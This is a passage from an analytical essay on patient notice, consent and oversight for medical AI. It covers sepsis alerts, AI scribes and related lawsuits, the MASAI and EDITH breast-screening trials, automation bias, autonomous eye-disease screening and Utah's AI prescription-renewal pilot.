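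A notice that said only "This hospital uses AI" would be nearly useless. Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* points out that hospitals may also use AI to schedule appointments, buy supplies and organise the car park, so a complete list would make the important entries hard to find. A better notice would tell patients and visitors that software monitors patients for sepsis but misses a substantial share of cases, and that they should call a nurse if something seems wrong, even if no alarm has sounded.

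Patients' options also depend on what the hospital allows. Under Martha's Rule in England, named after a girl who died of sepsis in 2021, patients and relatives can ask for an urgent review by a different team. A family warned that the software misses cases could ask for such a review.

### Patients who are unconscious or in an emergency

Many sepsis patients are too ill to follow an explanation, and there is little time to give one. At Mass General Brigham, half of the sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within about four hours of arriving. The software's alerts are meant to speed up treatment, and a nurse who stopped to explain the software before acting on one could delay it.

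Before using the score, the hospital could publish the score's threshold, its false alerts and the cases it misses. Patients' representatives could then question those choices while the hospital could still change them. The rules for emergency research require something similar when researchers cannot ask patients for consent.

During the emergency, staff could tell a relative about the score. The relative's permission would add little, but they might know something useful. For example, a daughter may know that her father is not normally confused, which his record may not show. She should understand that this is worth mentioning even if the score is low.

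Afterwards, the hospital could tell the patient or her family whether the score had missed the sepsis or staff had ignored an alert. With that information, they could complain, seek compensation or ask for changes. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* discusses AI in light of British rules that require openness after a patient is harmed. An honest account under such rules should include the score if it affected how quickly staff responded.

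### Tools that record the consultation

AI scribes record and transcribe a consultation, then draft the doctor's notes. Hospitals often ask patients' permission before using them. In San Diego, UC San Diego Health and Kaiser require patients' consent, according to iHeart's *A.I. In The Exam Room* (2026). California law requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

In April 2025, Sharp HealthCare, the largest integrated health system in San Diego, was introducing Abridge's AI scribe throughout its organisation (Abridge, 2025). That November, a patient named Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp, alleging that a clinic had recorded his July appointment without his consent (Becker's, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). He says he found out by reading his medical notes.

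According to KPBS (2025), Saucedo's lawsuit also alleges that the app sent audio of everything said in the room to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it. It further alleges that the tool automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when a patient said this had never happened. Sharp told reporters that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax.

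If the claim about the charts is true, the problem is worse than a missing consent form. A chart is only evidence that a patient consented, and a tool that records consent by default makes that evidence worthless, even for patients who did agree. The doctors would also have let through false statements about conversations they had just had, which would suggest they may not check the rest of a draft carefully either.

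In April 2026, patients filed a similar proposed class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare over the same scribe, TechTarget reports.

### Relatives in the room

A scribe also records anyone who comes along with the patient. If a daughter describes her father's symptoms, a rule that requires everyone in the conversation to agree would seem to require her agreement too. Her father can't consent for her, just as a robotaxi passenger can't consent for a cyclist. But Becker's summary of the California rule mentions only the patient and the clinician.

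She may also have more to lose than he does. She might mention her own depression or her sister's cancer, and a company she has never dealt with could end up holding a recording of it. A doctor can solve most of this by asking everyone in the room for permission, asking again if someone new arrives, and turning the tool off if anybody refuses. The sister isn't there to be asked, so the best protection for her is to leave irrelevant details out of the notes and delete the audio quickly.

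### Stakes or data law

A mistake in an AI scribe's draft note can do harm, but the doctor was at the visit and can correct it. A sepsis score that wrongly stays low may leave a dying patient unchecked. Yet hospitals often ask patients for permission to use the scribe and hardly ever for permission to use the score, so whether they ask seems to depend more on recording and privacy law than on the danger to the patient's health.

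There is some reason to ask patients' permission for an AI scribe but not for a risk score. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over their bodies and health information, but less clear claims over the tools a clinician uses to think. A patient can also refuse a scribe easily, because the doctor can type the notes herself. Asking permission makes sense when refusal is easy and protects something that belongs to the patient.

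The score needs more scrutiny because nobody has to ask patients about it. That scrutiny has to come from people who can test the score on thousands of patients, such as the hospital's own staff, outside researchers and regulators.

### New duties to disclose

Some American states now require notice. Since 1 September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, to tell their patients. Texas House Bill 149, in force since 1 January 2026, requires providers to tell the patient or a personal representative about AI used in the patient's health care. They must do so no later than the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

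Under the first law, a Texas doctor who acts on a sepsis alert probably has to tell the patient about it. It is less clear whether anyone has "used" AI on a patient if the score stayed low and nobody came to see them. The second law's notice tells people they are interacting with an AI system, which describes a chatbot better than a score in the background.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, is narrower. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer isn't required if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The law does not cover a sepsis score, because the score isn't a message to the patient. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*, a company blog post, says that the lawsuits over AI scribes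 rely on older privacy statutes because California's newer AI laws don't focus on recording in the exam room.

Alberta's medical regulator goes further. CPSA's *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to* (21 May 2026) says physicians and physician assistants must inform patients whenever they use AI, including scribes. They must also explain its role, benefits, risks and limitations in plain language and obtain "meaningful consent where appropriate". Read literally, the guidance would require a doctor to explain that most sepsis alerts are false, but it does not say when consent is appropriate or what to do if the patient is unconscious. Italian law has a similarly broad duty to inform patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

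## Breast screening: AI as a reader and the right to refuse it

Women in two large trials of AI in breast screening got notice beforehand and a way to refuse, which patients with a sepsis score rarely get. The Swedish trial, MASAI, has published its main results. The British one, EDITH, started inviting women in November 2026. In both, a woman who refuses AI still has her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and human experts read it in the usual way.

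### Two readers, and where AI fits

Double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, is standard in European screening programmes. If they disagree or are unsure, colleagues may discuss the case at a consensus meeting or a third reader may decide. The programme then tells the woman her result is normal or recalls her for more tests.

A second reader finds few additional cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. The second reading also doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

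AI can take over some of this work in three ways:

- **As a second reader.** One radiologist and the software each read the scan, and humans settle any disagreement.
- **As triage.** The software scores every scan, then one radiologist reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores.
- **As the only reader.** No radiologist looks at a scan unless the software flags it.

A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD compared double reading by two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI and with AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer, which was within the margin the study allowed. Two radiologists also read all the scans, so no woman's result depended on the software alone.

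### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial tested the use of AI to triage scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported procedure. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or lower, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score as they read. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after looking for themselves.

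| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 29 per cent more cancers found, with 44 per cent less reading and almost the same number of false alarms.

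The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The readers missed some of these cancers at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. MASAI therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates this result.

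Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the additional cancers, if missed, would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need. The types of cancer found offer some support for both possibilities. AI-supported screening found ten more triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help show how many of the women benefited.

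The results come from one reading centre, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, so other programmes may not do as well.

### What women in Sweden were told

The screening invitation and text reminders included information about MASAI and a link to a website with details in Swedish and English. The ethics authority waived written consent. A woman who didn't want to take part had to tell staff at her screening visit, and then received standard double reading. Women who stayed in the trial did not know which group they were in.

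Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out, or about one in 600. Nearly all the women may have been content for software to help read their scans, or many may not have read the information or wanted to raise the subject with a radiographer waiting to take the X-ray. An opt-out rate doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is poor evidence of informed consent.

### The British trial

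EDITH's researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three groups: double reading without AI, AI in place of the second reader, and AI as triage. The researchers randomly assign each centre one approved AI product for the whole trial and one of the three procedures for each clinic day. The registry entry gave May 2026 as the planned start. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has now begun in Cambridge and that the other sites will follow in the coming months. The trial has no results yet, and recruitment is planned to continue until late 2028.

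Women learn about EDITH from their invitation letter, which links to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). They are included unless they opt out, by phone or email, when booking or at the appointment. Opting out is easier than in MASAI because a woman can do it before she is face to face with staff. If she opts out before or at the appointment, two experts read her scan without AI. If she opts out later, the researchers will leave her data out of the results, but they can't undo a reading the software has already done.

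Some women have registered a National Data Opt-out, which stops the NHS from sharing their records for research and planning. They might not realise that the software may still read their scans unless they separately ask the screening centre not to use it.

The sheet is clear and fairly frank. It warns that AI may lead to more recalls, which bring worry and additional X-rays. But its section on risks doesn't mention that a single reader might miss a cancer that a second would have found. It also promises that at least two human experts will make "final decisions about cancer detection". In the triage group, one expert reads a low-risk scan, so a normal result could apparently rest on one person's judgment. The promise may refer only to decisions to recall someone, but a woman could easily think it covers her normal result too.

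Patient representatives helped EDITH's researchers decide how many additional recalls would be acceptable, and the limit is two per 1,000 women. Hospitals using sepsis scores usually make this kind of choice without patients. The researchers will also record how many women opt out and ask some of them why.

Breast Cancer Now's *A survey about using AI in breast cancer screening* explains that, for the trial to run effectively, the researchers need to send patients' data to the AI platform without individual consent. An independent advisory group on confidential patient information supported this. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Consent to study participation AIMS Norway* instead asks women for written consent to take part in a randomised trial of AI in Norway's screening programme. Written consent is better evidence that a woman agreed, but women who sign may differ from those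 who don't, which makes the results a less reliable guide to what would happen across the whole programme.

### The case for a right to refuse

Women could refuse AI in both trials, but the trials don't settle whether they should keep that option once a programme uses AI routinely. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm give three arguments that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI.

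The first reason is that doctors help patients work out what they want and act on it, and a patient may not want software to take over part of that role. This reason is fairly weak in screening, because a woman does not normally meet the people who read her mammogram. The choices that depend most on her values, such as whether to have surgery, come later, when she can discuss them with a doctor.

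Their second reason, that AI may be biased and its workings opaque, applies directly to mammograms. MASAI did not record women's ethnicity, so it can't show whether the software worked equally well for all ethnic groups. EDITH will compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and income. Until researchers have made such comparisons, a woman from a little-studied group has a sensible reason to prefer human readers, though they too may read some women's scans less accurately.

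The third reason concerns AI's possible effects on society. A woman might accept that the software is accurate but still object to a health service in which radiologists gradually lose the ability to read scans without it, and making the software more accurate wouldn't address that objection.

*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?* (2020), a reply to Ploug and Holm, accepts the right but denies that it depends on the patient having a rational interest in refusing. If it did, someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The reply bases the right on autonomy and social pluralism instead. This fits better with the rest of medicine, where a competent adult can refuse an operation for reasons her surgeon finds foolish.

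But refusing an operation only requires the surgeon not to operate, while a woman who wants screening without AI is asking two experts to read her mammograms. In his slides for *AI threat to autonomy*, Holm (2024) describes the right as one to refuse AI involvement or receive "human only" care. A right to human-only care is a claim on other people's time, so it needs more defence than a right to be left alone.

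### What a refusal costs

One objection is that a woman who refuses AI may get worse care. If MASAI's results hold elsewhere, refusing lowers her chance of having a cancer found at that screening by about one in 700. She should know this before she decides, but the loss is small compared with that from skipping screening, which she is free to do. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial* reports that about 30 per cent of women invited in 2024–25 did not take up the offer. If some women would stay away rather than let software read their scans, giving them human readers protects their health as well as their autonomy. Human readings could also be slower where radiologists are scarce, so programmes should tell women how long they would wait.

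A second objection is that refusals use up staff time that other patients need. The reply to Ploug and Holm would limit the right if it cost too much or deprived others of adequate care. So far, the extra time needed is very small. In MASAI, double reading took 0.92 more readings per woman than the AI procedure, which is just over a minute at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, refusals at the Swedish rate would add about three hours of reading. If 10 per cent refused, they would add about 184 hours, or a little over a month of one radiologist's time. A programme could probably spare that time, although the British shortage of radiologists is getting worse. LBC quotes the president of the Royal College of Radiologists as saying that over a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

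The third objection is that women cannot use the right to refuse AI once no all-human service remains. A programme that hires only enough radiologists for the AI procedure may eventually have nobody to read the mammograms of a woman who refuses. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should also have a right to a second opinion, which need not come from a physician. A different AI system could give that opinion even if radiologists were scarce. This would help a woman who distrusts a particular product, but not a woman who objects to any use of AI.

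This is the most serious of the three objections in the long run, but screening programmes will need pairs of human readers for some time anyway. In MASAI, the software failed to score 0.7 per cent of the scans assigned to it, about four times the share of women who opted out. EDITH will give two human readers to women whose scans the software can't read, for instance because of breast implants. Women who refuse AI could use the same service. It wouldn't have to exist at every hospital, since one unit in Malmö read the scans from all four MASAI sites. However, a health authority would have to commit to paying for it, because women can't use a right to refuse AI unless there are radiologists to read their scans.

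### Human readers and human drivers

A screening programme can exclude one woman's scan from the AI procedure without changing how anyone else's is handled. A pedestrian has no comparable way to ask for human drivers, because everyone on a street shares it with the same cars. Granting her request would take the robotaxis away from all their passengers.

The woman also has an appointment, a phone number and weeks in which to call. Opt-outs are therefore a reasonable safeguard in screening, while a pedestrian has to rely on a public authority.

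Even in screening, an opt-out protects a woman only from having AI used on her own scan. If the programme cuts its staff because AI saves time, she may wait longer for a biopsy along with everyone else.

### When the software is wrong

Most women will not refuse, so their safety depends partly on whether radiologists can recognise the software's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

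| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference unless the suggestion was wrong. In those cases it helped a lot, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

The danger is probably smaller in a real clinic than in the experiment. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, no patient's health was at stake, and a rating one step away from the correct one counted as an error even if it wouldn't have changed the patient's care. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone.

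Another experiment from the same year, by Mohammad Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, points in the same direction, although it was not a replication. It involved 92 radiologists and 15 mammogram cases. The radiologists tended to follow the AI's suggestions whether they were right or wrong, and neither explaining the suggestions nor encouraging scepticism towards AI made much difference.

Radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software. It flagged about 1 per cent of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 per cent of them. Lång and colleagues also note that the rate of false alarms did not rise, and conclude that seeing the scores did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. But a radiologist can also trust a low score too much and miss a tumour. The later interval cancer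 results are better evidence on this, and they are reassuring.

Lång and colleagues acknowledge that this could change as radiologists get used to the software. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 scans that scored 7 or less. At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist would read such scans for about 100 hours to find one cancer. The safety operator in Tempe had a similar job. Unlike the operator, a radiologist can take as long as she likes over each scan, but if she misses a tumour on a low-risk scan, no second reader will look at it.

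### What a second reader adds

A second reader is most useful when she makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the software overlooks a tumour, and a radiologist who has seen its reassuring output has a 70 per cent chance of overlooking it too. A second radiologist who hasn't seen the output has a 20 per cent chance. Both miss the tumour 14 per cent of the time. If the second radiologist sees the same output and it affects her equally, both miss it 49 per cent of the time. These percentages are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the two radiologists' mistakes are otherwise unrelated. In practice a faint tumour is hard for everybody to see, so the second reader would add less in both cases.

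MASAI used a second reader only for scans that the software scored 10, and she could see both that score and the first radiologist's assessment. The researchers wanted the score to influence the readers, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans should be less likely to raise false alarms on them, and she should look harder at high-scoring scans, where cancer is common. The trial's results suggest that this works on the whole. But a programme that reads scans this way shouldn't describe its two readers as independent checks on the software.

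Other designs keep the judgments separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists could not see the software's results while reading, and scans it flagged went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. In EDITH's second-reader group, the software is used only after an expert has looked at the scan, while in the triage group the experts know its result from the start. EDITH will also track how readers' behaviour varies with their experience and time on task, so it may show whether the order matters.

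Refusing AI does not guarantee two independent opinions either. In the part of Sweden where MASAI took place, the second radiologist normally sees the first one's assessment, whether or not AI is used.

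## Medical AI that decides without a clinician

Some medical software decides without a clinician, whereas in the Swedish screening trial a radiologist read every mammogram, whatever score the software gave it. LumineticsCore diagnoses an eye disease from photographs. In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing software meant to renew prescriptions by itself once physicians have checked enough of its early work. Unlike a pedestrian who meets a robotaxi, patients can decline to use either system. But no clinician is there to catch a mistake when the software makes it, so people have to exercise control before or after the decision.

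### Diagnosing eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It often has no early symptoms and can eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised software called IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, to detect it. This was the first device the agency had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both of the patient's eyes. The software recommends seeing an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, and repeating the test in 12 months if it doesn't.

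The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need a specialist anyway, and pregnant women, in whom retinopathy can progress quickly.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. Professional photographers then took wider images and scans of the same eyes. An independent reading centre graded these without seeing the software's answers. The software gave an answer for 819 of the 852 patients with complete data:

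| | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild |
|---|---|---|
| Software said to see a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Software said to return in a year | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 87 per cent of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90 per cent of those without it (its specificity). The researchers had set targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent in advance. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and the company paid for the trial, but the outside graders and advance targets make this conflict of interest less worrying.

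A false alarm sends a patient to a specialist unnecessarily. A missed case is worse, although the disease usually develops slowly and the software may detect it the next year if the patient returns. Many patients never see a specialist. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, young people with diabetes received either a test with this software at their clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

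The FDA requires the labelling to warn clinics that the device provides only a screening diagnosis and that they must advise patients to get follow-up care. The clinic largely determines whether the patient learns that no clinician looked at her pictures. She should also be told that the software looks for only one disease. Otherwise, she may think a normal result means she was checked for glaucoma too.

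The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as authorised, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do both. A clinic would presumably still be liable if it tested a patient with symptoms or failed to pass on a referral.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

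Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing agency not to enforce certain state rules against a company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state announced the pilot in January 2026. For 12 months, Doctronic's software could authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of a Utah resident's existing prescription, but it could not start a drug or change a dose.

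The agreement's list had 192 entries, mostly for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Some, such as vitamin E, need little supervision. Controlled substances are excluded, but the list included blood thinners and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

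A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent version of the prescription.
3. It asks her whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

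The software must involve a physician if it finds a different dose on record, conflicting answers, a complicated case or a possible problem with the drug. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to Doctronic's physicians. If the software cannot read the label or match the name on it, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.

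The agreement did not require the software to see the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this gap. A record might show that a patient taking metformin for diabetes has failing kidneys, or that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. But the memo says that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record, such as when a covering clinician works through a queue of requests. It recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both.

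The memo justifies this partly by saying that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That claim is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The memo also proposes requiring laboratory results for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, or any of three blood thinners, all of which were already on the list.

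### Three stages of review

Under the agreement, physicians check fewer renewals as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Renewals covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients (later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group) | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5 to 10 per cent each month |

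The state must approve the move from the first stage to the second. The pilot was still in the first stage when the first five months of results came out in May 2026.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewing prescriptions in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who judged almost a third of these referrals overly cautious.

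Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two physicians approved 97 per cent of the renewals the software recommended. At that rate, out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of these, and the second would also decline to approve about 22 of those 65.

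The 97 per cent figure is generous, because a second opinion could only raise it. The data also came from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. More importantly, the physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might miss it too. In the LumineticsCore trial, by contrast, the graders had better pictures than the software, so they could find what it had missed.

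Grouping the drugs makes the first stage longer, but some drugs could still get little physician review. The agreement lists about 40 drugs in its cardiovascular class. If that class counts as one medication group, common statins and blood pressure pills could make up almost all of its 250 prescriptions, and the software could then renew a rarer drug that physicians had hardly reviewed. Even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1 in 85.

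After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside security testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented it from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops reduce the concern about opioids, but someone who lies to get a drug on the approved list could still hurt themselves.

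### The medical board's request

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the software was live. The board argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who may mention a headache or rash when they come for a renewal. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

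The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical specialists had reviewed the plan beforehand and that physicians were still approving every renewal. This was a good answer for the first stage, but it didn't address the board's main concern, renewals that no physician would see in time.

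Like the Austin school district, the board had relevant expertise and a duty to protect people, but it could only advise. The office that made the decision must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it is judging a project it helped to create.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised a similar objection, holding that AI should complement clinicians' judgment, not replace it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension and warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the software recommends.

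The criticism had some effect. The state set up a working group with the board. Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams and gels, met the board before its own Utah pilot began in October 2026. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### The name on the prescription

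Under the agreement, injured patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But the company claimed in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, although its published summary of changes to Doctronic's contract doesn't list this change.

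Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The state's FAQ says that the licensing standards for such physicians are "untouched", but in the agreement the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules, including some on unprofessional conduct, against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. This makes it harder for the state to use the physician as a scapegoat. It also means that the name doesn't show that a responsible person looked at the case, though a patient or pharmacist would naturally assume so.

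An injured patient would need evidence of what the software asked and why it approved the drug. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, but the agreement excuses its software from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. She might therefore struggle to prove her case even if she had a right to compensation.

### Control without a clinician in the room

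The four questions about control get different answers here from those in a consultation:

| Question | LumineticsCore | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reasons does it respond to? | Patients', with missed cases and false alarms weighed in advance through the trial's targets | Patients', with safety and easy access weighed by the company and the state |
| Who can change its behaviour in time? | Clinic staff, who can refer a patient despite a normal result | The patient and the pharmacist, before she takes the drug |
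| What does that person know? | The published error rates and the patient's symptoms | Her other prescriptions, but perhaps not what she told the software |
| Who answers for harm? | The company, if the clinic used the software as authorised | The company, and possibly the named physician |

In both systems, the people with the most control never see the individual patient. They decide which patients and diseases, or which drugs, the software may handle, so their choices affect thousands of decisions at once. For example, removing flecainide from the list prevented every mistaken flecainide renewal, including those a tired physician might have approved.

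Limits can also vary with how dangerous a drug is. The state's memo proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel get only 30 days' supply at first, answer questions about bleeding at every renewal, and see a physician after about 90 days. This is better than treating all the drugs alike, because a mistake with a blood thinner can be fatal.

Staged review tests whether the limits are right, and later audits check for problems that the early reviews missed, but small audits are bad at finding rare faults. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in one of every 200. A physician who reviews a random 5 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of the five mistakes. Reviewing more renewals for riskier drugs and fewer for vitamins would find serious errors sooner for the same amount of work.

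The last form of control is the power to stop. Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but using that power depends on knowing that something is wrong, and the state gets most of its information from the company's monthly reports. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. The FDA has to review significant changes to LumineticsCore. But according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah.

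### Operating areas and safe stops

A list of approved drugs, like a robotaxi's operational design domain, limits the software to tasks that somebody thinks it can do, and both can grow as evidence accumulates. Passing a case to a physician is the equivalent of a robotaxi's safe stop. LumineticsCore does something similar by giving no result if the photographs are too poor.

Medical software can't detect as easily as a robotaxi when it is outside its permitted limits. A robotaxi can usually determine from maps and sensors where it is and whether it's raining. Doctronic's software can easily check that apixaban is on the list, but it relies heavily on the patient to report whether she is stable. A patient who doesn't know that black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding may not mention them unless the software asks.

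The two kinds of stop also differ in how long they can last. A patient with two weeks of tablets left can wait while a physician reads her case, calls her or orders a blood test. A car in moving traffic may have a second or two to respond, and even a stopped car may be blocking an ambulance while it waits for remote assistance. It is therefore harder to justify letting medical software act when it's unsure. Unnecessary referrals to a physician do little harm, at least while there are enough physicians to handle them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the state said it was not in a hurry for that to happen.

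However, waiting can be unsafe. A patient who suddenly stops taking apixaban has a higher risk of stroke. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of most non-controlled drugs without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. An emergency refill is a better safe stop than refusing, because the patient stays on her treatment while a human decides.

Errors are also easier to detect in robotaxis than in prescription renewals. When a robotaxi hits someone, its sensors record the crash and there are often witnesses. A wrong renewal may harm a patient slowly, and she or her next doctor may blame her illness. A lack of reported incidents in Utah is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar record would be for a robotaxi fleet.

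### What would make a patient's agreement informed

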